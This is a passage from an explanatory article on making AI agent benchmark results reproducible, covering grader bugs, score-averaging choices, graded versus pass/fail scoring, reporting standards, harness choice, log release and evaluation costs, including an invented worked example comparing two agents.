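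| Telecom | The command misread four files | Scores fell by 59 to 82 points | Warnings about single actions, but no error |

The banking and airline changes were deliberate, and they show that even a better grader makes old and new scores incomparable. The telecom result came from a bug. In some telecom runs, the agent works alone and also uses the customer's tools. The command identified these runs by one particular agent name, but four files came from a similar agent with a different name. For those files, the command rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, so every replayed customer action failed and it graded only what was left. One score dropped from 99% to 17%. A file from the agent with the expected name kept its original score, which confirms the cause.

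An outside contributor has written a fix for the bug, but the maintainers had not adopted it by 3 November. Since release 2.0, they have kept old and new results on separate leaderboard pages, which at least prevents readers from ranking them together.

### Averaging over task types

Weighting each task type equally, rather than each episode, would lower the invented set's score from 62.5% to 57%, the average of 80% for the water experiments and 33% for the plants.

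Ye and colleagues' ScienceWorld results show that this choice can reverse a ranking. They compare their agent, after a first stage of training on recorded examples, with a competing agent called StraTA:

| Category | Episodes | StraTA | Ye and colleagues' agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring | 28 | 55.7 | 26.8 |
| Testing conductivity | 83 | 54.4 | 59.1 |
| Finding things | 44 | 78.6 | 64.1 |
| Mixing chemicals | 5 | 16.3 | 86.6 |
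| Lifespans | 15 | 100.0 | 83.3 |
| Average over episodes | 175 | 63.5 | 58.1 |
| Average over categories | | 61.0 | 64.0 |

StraTA leads by 5 points if each episode counts equally and trails by 3 if each category does. The five chemistry episodes cause the reversal, because they make up 3% of the episode average and 20% of the category average. Weighting categories equally is reasonable if chemistry matters as much as the others, but then a fifth of the score depends on five episodes. Ye and colleagues report the episode average, which puts this version of their agent behind.

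### What pass/fail scores leave out

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, argue that many benchmarks stop separating the best agents because of how they score results, not because the tasks have become too easy. Under pass/fail grading, a program that barely meets a speed requirement gets the same score as one that is ten times faster.

Their clearest example is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests whose official score reflects how well an agent did in each. They sorted the top ten models into tiers, starting a new tier whenever a model was significantly worse than the leader of the tier above. The official score produced three tiers. When they instead recorded only whether each model had matched the median human contestant in each contest, all ten fell into one tier, because five of them passed 39 of the 40 contests.

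A stricter pass mark moves the problem elsewhere. Requiring models to match the contest winner split the newer top ten into two tiers, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 then scored zero on every contest. Dong and colleagues propose a graded score instead:

s = log(J / J₀) / log(J₁ / J₀)

Here J is the agent's result, such as a program's speed, J₀ is the baseline result and J₁ is the result of a reference solution by a human or an expert. A result that fails the basic validity test scores 0, and other scores are limited to the range 0 to 3. If an expert doubles a program's speed, an agent that also doubles it scores 1, and one that makes it four times as fast scores 2. An agent that makes it ten times as fast would score 3.3, but the cap reduces this to 3 so that a single task can't dominate the average.

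Reporting a measured quantity instead of a pass or fail works only for tasks that have something to measure. Of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, 18 have tests that measure a quantity, compare it with a threshold and then discard it. Dong and colleagues re-ran 13 of these tasks and kept the quantities. On one task that three models always passed, Claude Opus 5 typically made the program 10.9 times as fast, while the other two models typically made it 1.3 times as fast. But they found no tasks with tests like these in samples from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld and τ²-bench, where a result is usually either right or wrong.

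Even when a task has a measurable quantity to grade, graded scores don't always separate agents better than pass/fail scores. On MLE-bench, pass/fail scores split the top ten agents into four tiers and graded scores split them into three. On SWE-fficiency, which measures how much agents speed up existing software, pass/fail scores split seven models into four tiers, while the official graded score put them all in one. The official score is a harmonic mean, which a few bad results can dominate. For example, speedups of 4, 4, 4 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 3.0 but a harmonic mean of 0.37.

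Pass/fail scores can also be wrong because the tests are imperfect, and grading doesn't fix this. On SWE-bench Verified, stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing repairs. Agents ranked next to each other near the top typically differ by only 0.2 to 0.4 points, so their order means very little.

Graded credit also makes scores harder to compare across papers. The score depends on the baseline, the reference and the cap, all of which researchers can choose differently. An agent that makes a program four times as fast scores 2 if the expert doubled its speed, but 1 if the expert also made it four times as fast. Speed also depends on the computer, so researchers need to measure the baseline and reference again on each new machine. Dong and colleagues therefore propose publishing fixed, dated baseline and reference solutions with the benchmark.

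Pass/fail benchmarks also lose comparability because companies replace them once the top scores bunch together. Across 57 reports on flagship models from seven AI companies, only a third of the agent results used the same benchmark, version, tasks and harness as the company's previous flagship. A graded benchmark might last longer, and researchers who record the underlying quantity can still calculate a pass rate from it. They can't recover the quantity from a pass rate, so Dong and colleagues had to re-run the Terminal-Bench tasks because the released logs contained usable quantities for only four of them.

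### Checks that would have exposed these errors

Most of the faults in this section would have been obvious from one more published number. Liu proposes several of the checks below, which take a few lines of code each:

| What to publish | What it would have exposed |
|---|---|
| Share of episodes that reached the grader | The Generalist's missing grades |
| Number of excluded episodes, by cause | Crashes and timeouts that shrink the total |
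| Total logged usage divided by usage counted once per call | Doubled costs |
| Who took each logged action: agent, simulated customer or grader | Reference solutions in agents' logs |
| Grader version, with a task-by-task comparison after re-grading | Changes in results on the banking and airline tasks |
| Share of replayed actions that failed | The collapse of the telecom scores |

Researchers can also calculate how much the missing grades could matter by scoring every ungraded or excluded episode first as a failure and then as a success. For the ten science experiments, the range is 50% to 70%. For the Generalist on HAL, it is roughly 30% to 79%, compared with 43% to 45% for Tool-Calling. These last two ranges overlap, so which harness was better cannot be determined from the published records.

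Another easy test is to run an agent that does nothing. Any points it earns show how much of a score requires no ability. This test would have been useful on the airline tasks. If the reference solution doesn't get full marks, the grader or the task is faulty.

Corrections need to reach people who already have the data. HAL's notes are on its website, but someone who downloaded the logs in August won't see them. Liu suggests that the archive include a machine-readable file listing each known error, the affected records and how to correct them.

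## What a reproducible report has to contain

Readers can run these checks only if researchers publish the counts, versions and logs behind their scores. Few do.

### How much benchmark papers disclose

Moghadasi and Ghaderi audited twelve well-known benchmark papers after failing to work out which of two SWE-bench scores to cite. Eight introduced agent benchmarks, such as WebArena and OSWorld. The other four introduced older static benchmarks, such as MMLU, in which a model answers questions or writes short programs without using tools. They scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of five fields, based on its text and public code.

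| Field | Needed for full marks | Agent papers | Static papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, number of tasks, grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Code version, prompt, tools, stopping rule, fixed container image | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | Sampling method, attempts per task | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, money or running time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Number in each category, linked to tasks | 0.31 | 0.62 |
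| Average | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

A container image is a packaged copy of an environment with all the software it needs. Developers usually refer to an image by a tag such as "latest", but they can reassign that tag to a different image. A digest, a checksum of the image, always identifies the same contents. None of the eight agent papers gave a digest, and none reported what it cost to run the agents.

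The averages are rough, because one person did all the scoring in a single pass and applied the rules unevenly. SWE-bench got half marks for inference settings because its paper doesn't name the software that ran one of its models, but AgentBench got full marks despite the same omission. MBPP, a static benchmark, got full marks for cost because its paper reports training compute, while SWE-bench got zero even though its paper reports it too. Giving MBPP zero as well would lower the static average from 0.66 to 0.59, still well above the agent average of 0.38. Removing the harness field, which applies only to agents, would lower the agent average to 0.36, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the field pulls that average down.

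The audit also covers only the papers that introduced these benchmarks. Researchers who later tested agents on them may have reported more. For OSWorld and MLE-bench, the auditor read only the abstract and the code repository's description, so the full papers may contain details that the audit missed.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi found many omissions but no false statements. They conclude that software should record the missing details automatically during each run, which would work better than having reviewers ask for them afterward. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a November review of agents for the physical world, describes three newer benchmarks with good reporting practices, but none has all of them. One reports results separately for each type of interface, one reports costs and hides its judge from the agent, and one classifies failures.

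### What the proposed standards require

Several groups have proposed standard contents for an evaluation report. Moghadasi and Ghaderi turned their five fields into a template for a manifest, a short file that the harness can write at the end of a run. Masters and colleagues proposed the rollout card, which packages the full episode records with the rules used to score them. In *ETA*, Chen, Huai and colleagues (2026) set out a "minimum reporting contract" for agents that control robot arms.

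| | Audit's manifest | Rollout card | *ETA* contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Benchmark version, number of tasks | Task and environment state in each episode | ID, text and seed of each task |
| Episodes | Number of failures by cause | Full record of each | Record of each, with a checksum |
| Scoring | Grader version, partial-credit policy | Every rule applied, with its code or version | Official success test |
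| Exclusions | Number of environment errors | List of what each score left out | Rules fixed before seeing results |
| Cost | Tokens, tool calls, time, money | Timing of steps | Turns, tool calls, tokens, time |
| Comparing two agents | Not covered | Not covered | Same tasks, seeds and budgets, with paired counts |

The manifest is the easiest to adopt. It takes about 30 lines of extra code in an existing harness, and a small program can check that the required fields are present. But that program doesn't check whether the values make sense, so it would accept a temperature of 999. The manifest also contains no individual episodes, so readers can't rescore the results.

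A rollout card makes rescoring possible by including each agent's messages, tool calls and results, any failures, and the files the agent produced. For every published score, a "drops manifest" lists which data the scoring rule read and which it ignored or excluded. For example, the manifest for a score based only on rewards shows that action times were left out, so a researcher interested in speed knows to go back to the full record. Masters and colleagues have published 21 such packages, 17 of which contain episode traces. They acknowledge that the format doesn't stop researchers from choosing a flattering score.

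The *ETA* contract has the most detailed rules for comparisons. A technical fault that invalidates one agent's episode also invalidates the other agent's matching episode. An agent that runs out of time in a working environment has failed. A paper may call seeds "held-out" only if the manifest proves that they were not used to develop the agent.

Chen and colleagues applied these rules to 40 tasks with ten seeds each. The agent succeeded in 56 of 400 episodes. Three of the failures were due to a simulator fault, but the plan counted every episode, so the official score is 14.0%. They give the score without those three, 14.1%, only as a diagnostic. The report also shows how the other episodes ended. The agent ran out of time in 215 and asked for human help in 66, although nobody was there to answer. These counts show that a longer time limit might have changed the score considerably. Their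 older experiments on self-improving agents predate the contract and don't consistently identify the model and prompt. The recorded results are still valid, but they are harder to repeat or to trace to a particular model.

Existing checklists cover other parts of the problem. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist, which conferences helped to establish, mainly covers training, including seeds, settings and hardware. Moghadasi and Ghaderi rate it as only partly covering an agent run. Zhu, Jin and colleagues' 2025 Agentic Benchmark Checklist is for people who build benchmarks, and covers whether tasks require the intended skill and whether the grader recognises success correctly. Both checklists are useful alongside a manifest, because a perfectly documented run with a faulty grader will reproduce the same wrong score.

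Governments have also begun to publish guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. The draft covers language models and agents, and has sections on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on the draft from Princeton, argues that accuracy alone is not enough and that evaluators should make reliability an objective in its own right. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the draft. It excludes agents from its scope but notes that many of its practices apply to them.

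Canada's industry department, ISED, wrote a shorter list for the same network. *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators state the purpose, method, model settings, limitations and any conflicts of interest. The technical formats above don't cover conflicts of interest. It also recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations, and warns that if two models' intervals overlap, the one with the higher score may not be better. A paired test can still reveal a difference when intervals overlap, as it did for the two ALFWorld agents.

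A shared file format would make these reports easier to find and compare. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from several institutions, launched one called Every Eval Ever in February 2026. The coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how evaluators can send a result to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, where the score appears on the model's page with a link to the full record. The format can't supply details the evaluator didn't record.

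### Recomputing, rerunning and confirming

Researchers use "reproducible" for three different goals, and a report may serve one of them well and another not at all.

The easiest way to reproduce a result is to run the scoring code on the saved episodes and check that the output matches the published number, but even this can be difficult. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce published results from OS-Harm, a safety benchmark for agents that use computers. The researchers had to make four changes to the published script before they could recover the original numbers. They had decided to stop the study unless they could reproduce every published value, which is a sensible safeguard for anyone measuring an improvement over someone else's result.

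An agent's score varies from run to run even when the model, harness and tasks stay the same. The original report has to state how much it varies so that anyone who reruns the agent can judge whether the new score agrees with the old one.

Confirming the claim requires new tasks. Researchers can draw fresh seeds from the same generator, or an independent organisation can write tasks that no developer has seen. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST has started a programme of independent testing and will grade models in selected areas on data that only NIST provides. A claim can fail on new tasks even if everyone who recomputes or reruns the original result gets the same number.

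| What to publish | Repeating the computation | Rerunning the agent | Confirming on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved episodes | Essential | Useful for finding differences | Not needed |
| Scoring rule, grader and exclusions | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| Episode manifest and environment version | Useful for matching records to tasks | Essential | Needed to avoid old tasks |
| Harness, prompts and model settings | Not needed | Essential | Essential |
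| Variation between runs | Not needed | Needed to judge agreement | Useful for planning the test |
| Description of the wider set of tasks | Not needed | Not needed | Essential |
| Working access to the model | Not needed | Essential | Essential |

The last row matters because companies withdraw hosted models. Once a model is gone, nobody can rerun the agent or test it on new tasks, however complete the report is. If someone saved the episodes, researchers can still repeat the computation. They can also replay the agent's recorded actions and grade them differently, as Liu did for the airline tasks. But they can't use the recorded replies to test a new harness, because the model would have received different prompts and might have answered differently.

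Some claims, such as that a new memory system helps agents, can be tested with a different model after the original is no longer available. A failure wouldn't show that the original result was wrong, though, because the memory system may have helped only the original model. To let others rerun their agents, researchers can include a model with downloadable weights in the comparison and publish a checksum of the weights. For a hosted model, they can at least give the dates of the runs.

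### A complete report for an invented comparison

PantryQuest is an invented text game in which an agent searches a house for ingredients and cooks a recipe. Each environment seed determines the house, ingredients and recipe. The Plain agent uses the game's official harness. The Mapper agent uses the same model and harness but also keeps a map of the rooms it has visited. The researchers want to know whether the map helps in new houses.

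| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Keeping a map raises the share of PantryQuest recipes that the agent completes |
| Environment | PantryQuest 2.1, with the generator's code version and the container digest |
| Model | Hosted model, exact version name, temperature 1, no sampling seed available, runs from 2 to 6 November |
| Harnesses | Code version and full prompts for both. The map is the only difference |
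| Limits | 50 commands per game, no time limit |
| Development window | Seeds 1 to 300, first used on 1 September, for studying failures and designing the map |
| Selection window | Seeds 10,001 to 10,200, first used on 12 October, for choosing among six map formats |
| Fresh window | Seeds 20,001 to 20,400, first used on 2 November, after the researchers froze both agents |
| Held-out split | Seeds 30,001 to 30,100, first used on 4 November. All recipes need an oven, and no recipe in the other windows does |
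| Plan | Published on 30 October. 400 pairs give 80% power to detect a 7-point difference if the agents disagree on a quarter of games |
| Runs | One per agent on each fresh and held-out game, plus two more on the first 100 fresh games |
| Success | The finished dish matches the recipe. Reaching the command limit is a failure |
| Exclusions | Four fresh pairs, because of three game-server crashes and one model outage. The plan excludes the whole pair if either agent has a technical fault |
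| Selection result | Mapper 137 of 200 (68.5%), Plain 115 (57.5%). The six map formats averaged 64% |
| Fresh result | Mapper 256 of 396 (64.6%), Plain 232 (58.6%) |
| Paired counts, fresh | Both succeed 198, only Mapper 58, only Plain 34, neither 106 |
| Difference, fresh | 6.1 points, 95% interval 1.4 to 10.8, exact McNemar p = 0.02 |
| Effect of exclusions | Between 5.0 and 7.0 points if the four missing pairs all favoured one agent |
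| Repeated runs | On the first 100 fresh games, Mapper completed 65, 62 and 66, and Plain completed 58, 60 and 57 |
| Held-out result | Mapper 41 of 100, Plain 40. Only Mapper 10, only Plain 9. 95% interval for the difference −7.5 to 9.5 points |
| Failures, fresh | Mapper: 101 command limit, 32 wrong dish, 7 invalid commands. Plain: 118, 35 and 11 |
| Cost per game | Mapper $0.42, Plain $0.30 |
| Total cost | $1,446 for 3,700 games, of which 2,300 were for development and selection |
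| Files | Manifest, result of every episode, full logs, scoring code |
| Conflict of interest | The researchers who designed Mapper also ran the test |

The abstract should report the result on the fresh games, where Mapper's completion rate was about 6 percentage points higher than Plain's, at a 40% higher cost per game. The report should also include Mapper's 11-point lead in the selection window, but not as the headline result, because the researchers used those games to choose the map format. Plain scored about the same in both windows, so there is no sign that the fresh games were harder. Selection may have inflated the earlier lead, but a 5-point drop between samples of this size could also be due to chance.

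The report doesn't support a claim about recipes in general. Mapper had almost no lead on the oven recipes, but with only 100 games the true difference could be several points in either direction. Plain also scored much lower on these recipes than on the others, so they are harder even for an untuned agent.

Including costs in the report also lets readers question whether the comparison is fair. Mapper costs 12 cents more per game, and Plain might close the gap if it had the same budget for a longer history or a second check of the recipe. Testing this would require another comparison.

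If the hosted model is no longer available next year, readers can still use the files to recompute every figure in the table and to pair a new agent's results with those of the two agents compared here, though the games will no longer be new.

### One harness for all, or the best harness for each

Researchers who compare models disagree about whether to give each model the same harness. A common harness removes one obvious difference, but it may suit one model better than another. The software-repair scores that Bjarnason and colleagues measured show how much the choice can matter:

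| Harness | Devstral-2 | DeepSWE-preview | Devstral-2's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| nano-agent for both | 63.5% | 31.4% | 32.1 points |
| R2E-Gym for both | 34.9% | 34.4% | 0.5 points |
| The better of the two for each | 63.5% | 34.4% | 29.1 points |

Nano-agent and R2E-Gym are both fair in that each gives the two models the same treatment. But a paper that used only nano-agent would report a large lead for one model, while a paper that used only R2E-Gym would report a tie.

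One reason to test each model with its best harness is that users want to know what a model can do when someone sets it up properly. But nobody knows which harness is best, so the result depends on how hard the researchers looked. A company that spends months tuning a harness for its own model and an afternoon on a competitor's will probably get a ranking that favors its own model. A heavily tuned harness may also fit the test tasks and work less well on others.

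For models in general, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that graders and scoring criteria should always be the same, but prompts and settings may vary if the aim is to find out what each model can do. Evaluators who adjust a prompt repeatedly should document every change, the reason for it and its effect. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) points out that most evaluations treat the model and harness as a single system, and argues that researchers need to vary the parts separately to learn what each contributes.

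If the budget allows, running every model with every harness shows whether the ranking depends on the harness. With two models and two harnesses, this takes only twice as many episodes as using a single common harness. If that is too many, the claim should match the design. A test with one harness supports a claim about the models in that harness, while a test with tuned harnesses supports a claim about complete agents. Testing with tuned harnesses also requires equal tuning budgets and tasks not used for tuning.

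### Open logs and their risks

Researchers can use saved episodes to answer questions that the original team never asked. Masters and colleagues analysed published logs from MAESTRO, a study of systems in which several agents work together on software. The typical failed run used 78,523 tokens, and the typical successful run used 11,586. This doesn't show that extra discussion causes failure, since harder tasks may both require more discussion and fail more often. But the difference raises a useful question about such systems, and finding it required no new runs.

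Logs can also contain passwords, personal data or instructions for an attack. Logs of successful runs contain solutions, and a company may later train a model on them. ISED advises evaluators to be as open as possible by default but to withhold dangerous material and part of the test set. It argues that withholding a small part wouldn't reduce contamination much, because developers can use the released tasks to generate similar ones for training.

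Evaluators can give different readers different levels of access to evaluation records. ISED distinguishes the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the system's developers, who may need to see exactly how it failed. A rollout card can be labelled as a full, redacted or access-controlled trace, or as containing only derived results or descriptive data, with a reason for anything missing. Chen and colleagues remove passwords and user details from their logs and publish checksums for records they keep private, but the checksums don't show outsiders that the original records were correct.

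Publishing each episode's result under an anonymous ID is a reasonable minimum, even when the logs must stay private. Readers can then recompute averages and paired tests, though they have to trust the grading. An independent group with access to the logs could check a sample of the grades. The case for releasing full logs is much stronger for public tasks with no sensitive content, because developers can already train on the tasks and outsiders have repeatedly found faults in the grading.

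### What rigour costs

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard ran 21,730 episodes for about $40,000, or $1.84 each. At that rate, comparing two agents on 500 software repairs would cost about $17,000 with the nine runs per agent needed to detect a 2-point difference, and about $66,000 with the 36 runs per agent needed to detect a 1-point difference. Software repairs may cost more or less than the leaderboard's average episode.

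Some benchmarks are far more expensive. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that running one model on 84 physical-world tasks cost about $9,913, or $118 per task, and the model completed only 16 of them. Running two such models on all 84 tasks would cost nearly $20,000. If the models disagreed on 21 tasks, one would have to win at least 16 of those, a lead of 13 percentage points, for a p-value below 0.05.

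If journals and conferences required enough runs to detect small differences, many university groups couldn't afford to publish on agents. Masters and colleagues cite estimates that the total cost of evaluating the most advanced models has been rising by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, which would add to the pressure on these groups. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends balancing the number of tasks and runs against the budget, and considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations are good practice.

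Most of the disclosure in the model report costs almost nothing, however, because the harness can record versions, seeds, failures and token counts during runs that the researchers are already paying for. Reviewers could therefore require complete reporting from everyone and let the number of episodes depend on the claim. At the leaderboard's average price, $500 buys about 136 paired games. If two agents disagree on a quarter of them, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 8 points either way, which is narrow enough to support a claim of a 15-point improvement but not a 3-point one.
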